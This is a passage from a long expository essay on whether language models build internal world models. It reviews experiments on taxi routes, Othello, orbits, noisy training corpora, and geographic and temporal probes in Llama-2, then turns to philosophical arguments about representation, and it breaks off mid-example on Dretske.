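A model can predict legal moves without representing much of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

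They therefore propose tests that use longer continuations. Suppose two taxi routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other, and the *compression* score measures how well a model's predictions reflect this. If the routes reach different intersections, some continuations are legal after only one of them. *Distinction recall* is the share of these that the model identifies.

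Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. One set of sequences followed the shortest routes, another followed the shortest routes after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third followed random walks.

| Training routes | Sequences (millions) | Legal next moves | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
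|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 31 | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models do very well on the usual measures, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a street map from the routes each model produced, they got streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the random-walk model made them. The map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to the real one.

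Detours exposed the weakness in practice. When random legal moves replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's choices, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With half of the random-walk model's choices replaced, 97 per cent of its routes were still valid.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal state at least 90 per cent of the time. They also tested whether the model had recorded the streets by inserting the vector for an intersection, adding a move, and checking which intersection's vector grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent.

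The model also used this map. When a taxi was one move from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It did so in 8 per cent of cases with vectors for random intersections, and never without a change. This meets the criterion for a causal world model and is a clear example of an exploited correspondence.

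The failures arose because the model sometimes represented its position incorrectly. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and a weak signal for the right intersection can be overridden by the signal for a wrong one. This happened mostly late in a ride that was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the strange street map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

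The compression score also depended on how hard the rest of the ride was. Moving the destination further away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model's states still identified the correct intersection almost every time. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a map is missing. In the shortest-route models, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections, so the original verdict looks right for those models.

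### Orbits and new tasks

A world model should also help with new questions about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force depends on the two masses and the squared distance between them, but the formulas they found were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

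In one Othello experiment, researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few labelled games. If the model bases its predictions on the board, it should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Over many such labellings, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, no better than one without that earlier training (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, worse than the other transformer's 0.84.

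Vafa and colleagues found that the models tend to group boards with the same legal next moves, which is a likely reason. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the right one. A model that represented only these groups would have a homomorphic image of the game that merges boards whose differences matter only later. The taxi model's vectors also cluster by legal moves, but the individual intersections remain distinguishable. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this clustering is useful, because the model can still choose a legal move when it confuses the taxi's position with a similar intersection.

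Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure with gravity to how the experimenters encoded positions, in *From Kepler to Newton*. The training data divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and used a separate symbol for each, so neighbouring positions started out with unrelated vectors. After training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86. If all intervals count equally, the typical error is about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. The vectors therefore preserved only the rough shape of an orbit. In this analysis, Liu and colleagues examined only the vectors for the input symbols, so later layers may represent position more accurately.

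This loss matters for text too, since "Memphis" and "Nashville" are also arbitrary symbols that don't show that the cities are close together. In a simpler one-dimensional world, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They also trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the training examples to keep small errors from building up. Models given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses to it, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions represented the force, as Newton did. A model can therefore learn different structures from the same world, depending on how much of the past it can use.

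### Describers who make mistakes

The experiments discussed so far use accurate descriptions, but Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

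The obvious test, whether the model finds the correct solution more likely than a wrong one, is misleading. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and ten possible wrong ones, and the model can't predict which error will appear. If it copies the frequencies in the corpus, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct one wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore measures

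$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

where the sum covers every error the program could make. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50 per cent.

When the corpus was split evenly between correct solutions and random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 59 per cent, above the correct solutions' share of the corpus. Smaller models scored below 50 per cent, partly because they gave probability to solutions that never occurred. The preference for correct solutions also appeared when the corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution. The correct one then received 36 per cent of the probability, compared with 20 per cent in the corpus.

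When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the advantage disappeared. Corrected for solution length, scores were between 47 and 49 per cent at all four sizes. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false one in 72 per cent of pairs. This pattern is expected from averaging, which reduces random errors but not shared bias.

Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave similar results, scoring 55 to 57 per cent with random errors and about 50 per cent with a consistent rule. When the error depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn, the score fell to between 43 and 45 per cent. The score seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. One exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem. The score was still 56 per cent, and Krestnikov has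 no explanation for it. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who withdrew three claims from an earlier version after this stricter measure failed to support them.

Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for instance by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models did not favour the original paragraphs. This makes sense if the replacement pairs names one to one, because the altered text then describes a world with the same relational structure, and that structure alone doesn't determine which names are right.

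### Many imperfect experts

A model can also beat its sources because of the way it chooses an answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that sampling at a low *temperature* can have this effect. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$, a temperature $T$ changes it to

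$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so a lower $T$ favours the most likely moves.

Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the others are evenly divided among six mistakes. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 per cent of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. But if the other 60 per cent all make the same mistake, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of that mistake to 69 per cent. Like a majority vote, a low temperature favours the most common move even when that move is a mistake.

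In this example the model has learned only how often people choose each move. The improvement comes from the choice of output and does not require more accurate internal states. Krestnikov's score excludes this effect, which may be why his gain of nine percentage points looks modest.

### How far the results carry over to human text

A random walker visits streets without any purpose, whereas people write about what interests them and leave out what their readers already know. Two of the comparisons above hint that purpose matters. Taxi models trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps than the one trained on random walks. When Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to two Othello models, the one trained on synthetic games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Skilled players and efficient drivers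 avoid most of the possible positions and routes, so records of their games and trips contain little information about those positions and routes. The taxi comparison is confounded, because the random-walk model was also larger and was trained on 30 times as many sequences as the shortest-route models.

Human text also has advantages over text from these worlds. A taxi model must infer Manhattan's layout from compass directions, but a language model can read that Broadway crosses Seventh Avenue at Times Square. It can also compare different sources, such as a travel diary and a timetable, while most artificial corpora come from a single program. Because some differences favor human text and others favor artificial corpora, one can't assume that a language model's map of the world is better or worse than the taxi model's map of Manhattan.

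Size is another difference. The largest model in these experiments has about 3 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. Each learned one narrow subject, usually a world with a finite number of states in which the symbols record any chance events. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to general language models from 2024 and earlier, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21, so it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently. That test used only the model's answers, and the taxi model shows that such a score can be low even when the internal map is good.

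## Measurements of place, time and colour in trained models

One can write down the world-to-text map for a program that describes taxi rides, but nobody can for natural text. Researchers can still compare a trained model with the world by recording the model's internal states for thousands of names and checking how well those states match real locations and dates. They then run the same check on simple word statistics to see how much of the match was already in the text before a large model processed it.

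### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Later work tests the claim made in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions in space or time and fed each name to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They recorded the activity at the last piece of each name and fitted linear probes to it. The table gives $R^2$ on names not used in the fitting, for the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

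| List | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Newspaper headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

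A score of 0.91 means that the typical error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average location. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, never scored more than 0.02 above the linear one, so nearly all the information that either could find was in linear form. Scores were lowest for New York, probably because few people write about its individual schools and bridges.

Scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, a family of models trained on about a seventh as much text. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the place name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. About a quarter of the worldwide names originally ended in a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state or province to the front,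 as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so many of the names give the rough location.

### A map or a list of countries

A probe can score well even if the model has no map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country at right angles to all the others. A probe could then give the Peru direction a weight equal to Peru's average latitude, and do the same for every other country. It would place Lima and Cusco at the same point but still score well, as a baseline of country averages does.

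Such vectors would preserve no geography except which places share a country. In them, France would be as far from Belgium as from Peru. The probe would do equally well if someone shuffled the countries around the globe before fitting it, because the layout would come entirely from the coordinates used in the fitting.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out, then used them to estimate the locations of places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.07 when the probes were fitted on data that included other places in the same country and 0.16 when they were not. For American states it rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and for the boroughs of New York from 0.26 to 0.43,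 which is close to chance.

The probe tended to place the omitted countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of labels could produce the same result. A label for West Africa, for example, would help a probe to place Ghana even if it had been fitted on Ghana's neighbours but not on Ghana itself.

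Other methods leave less room for the fitting itself to produce an order. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took a few early and a few late State of the Union addresses, subtracted the sum of one group's vectors from that of the other, and ranked all the speeches by their cosine similarity to the result. They report that this put speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. But presidents talk about the wars, budgets and opponents of their day, so the order could come entirely from the vocabulary.

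### The same test on static vectors

Barenholtz tested how well a probe does when no network has processed the names. He used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, the worldwide places and the historical figures, and kept their split between names for fitting and names for testing. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors from three standard collections. Probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

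Averaging the word vectors for "St. Peter's Basilica" mixes everything people write about saints, Peters and basilicas. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia article vectors, which distinguish places that share a name. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have an article vector. The correlations within countries and centuries show how well each method orders items after their group's average is subtracted.

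| Representation | Coordinates, $R^2$ (lat. / long.) | Order within countries, $r$ (lat. / long.) | Median error (km) | Year of death, $R^2$ | Order within centuries, $r$ | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
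| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The article vectors close most of the gap. They match Pythia on coordinates, and their small difference from Llama-2 on dates could be due to chance. They have an advantage because someone has already identified which Arlington is meant, whereas a language model must infer this from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places.

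Whether they match Pythia depends on the measure. The two have nearly the same $R^2$ for coordinates, but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out a large improvement elsewhere. Pythia must therefore place some locations very far from where they are.

Llama-2's own input layer assigns a static vector to each piece of a place name. The average of these vectors gives an $R^2$ of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the separate word vectors. $R^2$ rises to 0.88 on the same places in later layers, as the network combines the pieces and retrieves what it has learned about the whole name.

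Barenholtz extended the comparison to inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a "pain axis" in 25 language models, a direction that separates descriptions of painful events from others. Averaged word vectors gave a randomly chosen pain sentence a higher score than a control sentence 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasure, at 66 to 71 per cent, whereas every language model in the original study could separate the two. Word vectors also identified which of twelve feelings a character had in 41 to 51 per cent of stories that did not name the feeling, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing.

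### Order within countries and across continents

Countries account for 96 per cent of the variation in latitude and 97 per cent of that in longitude, so predicting from a place's country alone gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Llama-2 scores lower. Its latitude score rose from 0.88 to 0.93 when Barenholtz replaced each estimate with the average estimate for all places in the same country, so the differences the probe found between places in the same country added more error than information. Dates show the same pattern, since no method in the table orders people within a century with a correlation above 0.14.

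Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. This is true of the probes, but the models' states contain more local order than the table shows. When he removed from Llama-2's states everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the probe couldn't place anything on the world map, but its correlation with position within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because fitting a probe to the whole world mainly reduces errors between countries, which are much larger, and gives little weight to the directions that separate north from south within France. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves 70 per cent of the variation within countries unexplained.

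Static vectors also contain some of that local order. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond country membership, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation at random left the correlations at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of Llama-2's order within countries is therefore not a linear copy of the static vectors.

In the hardest test, which left a whole continent out of the fitting, every method did worse than if it had placed everything at the average location of the test places. $R^2$ for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.31 and −0.74 for Pythia, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

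These scores show that the probes don't carry over to new continents, but they can't show that the vectors lack an orderly layout there. To place the Americas, a probe fitted to the other continents must extrapolate to longitudes barely covered by its training data. The theory of Karkada and colleagues gives a reason to expect this to fail even if the vectors are perfectly map-like. In their account, a probe approximates latitude or longitude by a sum of waves, and weights that make the waves add up to a straight line over Africa, Asia and Europe need not do so over the Atlantic.

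Missing centuries are easier for a probe to predict, because it can have examples from both sides of the gap. When Barenholtz left out everyone who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error for those people was 97 years with Llama-2 and 183 with GloVe, close to the errors for random omissions (101 and 174). If each century had an unrelated label, a probe would guess roughly the average of the remaining years, which is before 1550. So both Llama-2's vectors and the static vectors encode the order of the centuries. Across all five periods, including the earliest and latest, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static vectors.

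### What the structure is structure of

If a probe can predict latitude from static word vectors, co-occurrence statistics contain enough information to recover it, and no later layer had to construct it. The scores are also a lower limit on what text preserves, because averaging word vectors ignores word order.

To find out what a probe might be detecting, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names varies with location. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Names of western places were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and names of southern places were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

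A direction that predicts longitude could therefore represent longitude, membership in a group of countries, or a spelling convention that is more common in the east. These usually go together, so a good score on ordinary places doesn't show which one the direction represents. Unusual places can help distinguish them. French Guiana is in South America but uses the euro and has French schools and courts. A model that relies on institutions should place it too close to France, while one that relies on location should place it between Suriname and Brazil. Barenholtz recommends tests like this, where an item's position differs from what its name and associated words suggest.

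"Superficial statistics" and representations of the real world are less mutually exclusive than Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast suggests. The statistics are partly a product of geography. Dengue appears in texts about the tropics because the mosquitoes that carry it live there, and neighbouring towns share words because they share weather, roads and history. Static vectors do well, which shows that the world-to-text map preserves a good deal of geography, which the composed map depends on. This doesn't settle whether a model's states are about places or about the words people use for them, and Barenholtz says explicitly that his results don't rule out internal models of the world.

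### Colour and the other senses

Researchers can compare a model's representation of colour with human vision. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors for colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all small models by current standards, with the colours' positions in the perceptual space CIELAB. According to Williams, two methods of comparison both found a modest but statistically significant match. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete structural match unlikely, because many things besides perception affect how people use colour words.

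Later studies examined models' answers instead of their internal states. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared GPT models' similarity ratings for pairs of stimuli with human ratings for pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. The ratings correlated significantly in all six. The models' ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart are close together because they sound alike.

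The study presents these results as a lower bound on how much one can learn about perception from language alone. That holds only for models trained without images, and GPT-4's training included them. Another weakness is that the colour test described colours by hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could partly succeed by comparing those numbers, without having learned anything from how people talk about turquoise or navy.

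In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on the scales that people had used in two large surveys. According to the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), one survey covers six senses, including awareness of one's own body, and five parts of the body used in action, such as the hand and arm. The other covers properties such as pleasantness, size and how easily a word calls up an image.

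Xu and colleagues compared models with people on single scales and, using representational similarity analysis, on groups of scales. In an example from a Hong Kong Polytechnic University summary, "pasta" and "roses" may get similar ratings for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in taste and appearance, which a smell scale alone would miss. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), reports that models matched people best on properties that don't involve the senses or the body, less well on the senses, and least well on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, did better on properties related to vision than GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Images may be the reason, but the models differ in other ways too.

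The study's title states that models do "not" recover sensorimotor features, which is too strong because the results show a gradient. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) used agreement between people as a benchmark for four GPT models. Larger models came closer to the human ratings, but all four differed from people significantly more than people differed from one another.

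A model's poor ratings do not prove that it lacks the information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a finding by Wu, Conde and colleagues that training a model further on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance. The extra training may have taught the model new facts about sensation, or only how to apply an unfamiliar rating scale to what it had already learned. Probing the model before the extra training could help distinguish these explanations.

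### Human errors in models' answers

If text passes on people's picture of the world, models should repeat people's mistakes about it. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*. They asked each model for the compass direction between the cities in 14 pairs, repeating each question ten times. In seven of the pairs, the relation between the states, countries or continents suggests the wrong answer, as it does for San Diego and Reno.

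On those seven pairs, GPT-4 was right 33 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 16 per cent and Llama-2 7 per cent. On the other seven, all three scored between 86 and 89 per cent. No model ever got the direction between Rome and Philadelphia right, though all three were always right about Lisbon and New York, where the common belief is correct. The models were wrong about Rome more consistently than the people in Tversky's experiment, as one would expect if a model gives the majority view as its standard answer.

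The difficulty of the questions may also explain the errors. Toronto lies four degrees south of due east from Portland, Oregon. A model repeating the human error would answer "north-east". "East" is also wrong, but only slightly, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two answers. Fulman and colleagues found that models generally did worse when the true direction was close to due north, south, east or west, and that most wrong answers on the misleading pairs got the main direction right. GPT-4 also failed all ten times on Quito and New York, which is almost due north of Quito, although the researchers had not expected this pair to mislead it.

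GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but still gave the wrong direction between them. It had the right latitudes from text based on surveys and atlases, but its answer followed the general belief that Canada is north of the United States. A model can thus contain both accurate and distorted geography, and the question determines which one appears in the answer.

Fourteen questions is a small sample, and these models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 did better than the other two on the misleading pairs, which suggests that the errors may shrink in better models.

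Probes are badly suited to finding inherited errors in a model. Suppose the model's states place all of Europe too far south relative to North America. A probe fitted to true coordinates on both continents can find a direction shared by European cities and use it to shift its estimates for them north. Those estimates would then look accurate even though the model's layout was wrong. Representational similarity analysis does not make this correction, so it would be a fairer test of whether the model places Rome too close to Miami's latitude.

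### Agreement between text-trained and image-trained models

Another approach is to compare models with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data represent things more similarly as they improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If a network trained only on text and one trained only on pictures arrange things in the same way, that arrangement probably comes from the world.

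In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of model size. They studied 204 pairs of one language model and one image model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Some of these models represent each item by several times as many numbers as there are items. With that many numbers, two unrelated sets of vectors can get a high similarity score by chance. Deeper models also tend to score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

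Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which text goes with which image and recomputing the final score many times. If $\tau$ is a score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled versions exceed, a raw score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 looks respectable, but if $\tau$ is 0.5 the corrected score is only 0.2.

The correction affected global measures much more than local ones. Global measures use the similarities among all the items at once. For one of them, centred kernel alignment, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase left. The local measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Only about 1 per cent of the neighbours would match by chance, and the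 correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models placed the same items near each other but at different distances. Comparisons of language models with video models gave similar results.

This result need not conflict with the results for places, because the two studies mean different things by "local". Language and image models match in local structure but not in global structure, while probes find the right country easily and the order of towns within it only with difficulty. Suppose 1,000 towns are divided equally among 100 countries that are far apart. A model that only groups towns by country would find the right nine nearest neighbours for each town and so pass a local test perfectly, even if the countries were arranged at random and the towns within them had no order. A probe fitted to true coordinates would also score well, because it could learn where each country belongs.

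Both sets of results therefore fit a model that preserves groups well and distances poorly, but they don't show that the groups are arranged at random. The newspaper map placed cities roughly correctly without being fitted to their coordinates, and the countries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out landed in roughly the right direction. A global measure can also miss a map that occupies only a few directions in a large space. Gröger and colleagues report a lack of evidence for global convergence, which doesn't prove that it is absent. They also compare models with each other rather than with the world, so a language model could match the world's global layout even if image models did not.

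Models also seem to store relations locally when they first read about them in a prompt. For example, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, told models that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol. The models could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother. Qin and colleagues swapped parts of the models' internal states and found that the models stored the two stated links mainly as separate pairs and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing all three people in one coordinate system beforehand. Models may treat geography learned in training differently, but the experiment shows that a model can answer questions about distant relations correctly without a global map.

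### Removing what text or people already predict

Most of these measurements compare a model with the world, or with people, one at a time. To separate the influences, one has to ask whether the model still matches the world after removing what a text statistic already predicts. The formula for composed correlations contains the quantity needed, the correlation $c$ between the remainders that the text does not predict. If $r$ is the correlation between text and world, $s$ between model and text, and $t$ between model and world, then

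$$c=\frac{t-rs}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}}.$$

Statisticians call this the *partial correlation*. Suppose a word count correlates with real distances at 0.5 and with a model's distances at 0.6. If the model's distances correlate with the real ones at 0.3, $c$ is 0, and the count accounts for all of that correlation. If they correlate at 0.6, $c$ is 0.43, so the model has geographical structure that this count does not capture.

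If the model learned only from text, that remainder also came from text. It may come from parts of the text that the count ignores, or from a more accurate measurement of the same statistic. Suppose a model contains exactly what a perfect count would show, and correlates with the world at 0.6. If the researcher's count is noisy and correlates with the perfect one at 0.8, it will typically correlate with the world at 0.48, and $c$ will be 0.41 even though the model has learned nothing beyond what the perfect count would show. A result of zero doesn't mean that the model lacks geographic information, because the removed count is itself partly a product of geography.

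Barenholtz ran a test close to this control. He fitted a linear map from static vectors to the states of Llama-2, subtracted its predictions and probed what was left. $R^2$ fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, depending on the static vectors, and from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33 for year of death. Removing equally large random parts of the states changed almost nothing. Static vectors thus share most, but not all, of the structure that the probe uses. A partial correlation would also have removed the static part from the coordinates, whereas he removed it only from the model's states. A richer text statistic might have removed more.

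The same formula can separate the world from people's beliefs about it, with human judgments in place of the text. Suppose people's estimates of distance correlate with real distances at 0.9, and a model correlates with the estimates at 0.85 and with the real distances at 0.8. The model's correlation with the real distances falls to 0.15 after controlling for the estimates, while its correlation with the estimates falls only to 0.50 after controlling for the real distances. Such a model would have learned mainly people's picture of the world, including their errors. If these two reduced correlations were swapped, it would have learned mostly from something more accurate than people's impressions.

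This control requires real values, human estimates and model states for the same items. For cities, the maps that Louwerse and Zwaan's students drew could supply the human estimates. For colour, models are usually compared with human perception already, so one would have to add a physical measure such as wavelength. If a model learned about colour only from people's descriptions of what they see, its states should match the colour wheel that people perceive and, after controlling for that wheel, have little in common with the order of wavelengths.

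## Whether representation carries over along a chain

Partial correlations can show whether a model's states match the world, the text or people's beliefs most closely, but not which of the three the states are about. Philosophers of science have good reasons to deny that representation is transitive, meaning that it always passes from one link of a chain to the next. We therefore can't infer that a model's states represent the world just because they represent text and text represents the world. Anyone who thinks the states are about the world has to explain what else text passes on that would make them so.

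### Isomorphism and the copied map

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues that representation can't consist in isomorphism, because the two relations have different logical properties. Isomorphism is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Every structure is isomorphic to itself. If a map is isomorphic to Tennessee, Tennessee is isomorphic to the map, and any second map isomorphic to the first is also isomorphic to Tennessee. Representation has none of these properties. A map of Tennessee does not normally represent itself, Tennessee does not represent the map, and a picture of a picture need not represent what the original picture shows.

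Suppose a museum photographs an old map of Tennessee for a catalogue, and a publisher copies the same map to sell to travellers. Both images match the old map equally well, but the photograph represents the map and the copy represents Tennessee. We can tell the difference from what counts as an error. If the old map shows a ferry that has since closed, leaving it out would be a mistake in the photograph but an improvement in the publisher's copy.

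The copy did get its content through a chain, but it did so by taking over the old map's subject, not by representing the old map. A model's states might be like the photograph, and count as correct when they match the text, or like the copy, and count as correct when they match the world.

Suárez's argument doesn't settle this, because a relation that is not transitive can still hold from end to end in particular chains. The argument also applies less directly to the matches that researchers measure, because these are approximate. The correlation bounds showed that if one structure matches a second well, and the second matches a third well, the first need not match the third well. But most measures of matching are symmetric, so they can't explain why the map represents Tennessee and Tennessee doesn't represent the map.

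Suárez separates the *means* of representation from its *constituents*. An engineer may learn about a bridge from a graph because the two share a structure, which is then the means. The constituents are what make the graph a representation of that bridge, "however incomplete or inaccurate", and Suárez calls the question of what they are the prior question.

One reply is to replace isomorphism with homomorphism, which can have a direction, as the map from cities to time zones does. This removes only the symmetry, because homomorphisms still compose and every structure still has a homomorphism to itself.

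Another reply adds a user. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* calls such accounts agent-based. They hold that the copy represents Tennessee because people use its match with Tennessee to find their way. If a driver tears the photograph out of the catalogue and navigates by it, the photograph becomes a map of Tennessee too. This handles the examples well but leaves open who uses a language model's states. If only human readers use them, their content depends on those readers, but if the model itself does, the match may be an exploited correspondence.

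### Why Dretske demanded certainty

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), defended the principle that information does carry over along a chain. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that a town has flooded, then the first carries the information that the town has flooded. A photocopy of a photocopy works the same way. To make the principle hold, he required that what a signal indicates have a probability of 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows.

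A lower threshold would break the chain. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus report a flood, of which 900 are true and 100 come from novels. Some state in a model becomes active for 100 passages, all fictional: 90 of the invented floods and 10 invented droughts. Let $C$ be the state's activity, $B$ a report of a flood and $A$ a real flood of the kind reported. Then

$$P(B\mid C)=0.9,\qquad P(A\mid B)=0.9,\qquad P(A\mid C)=0.$$

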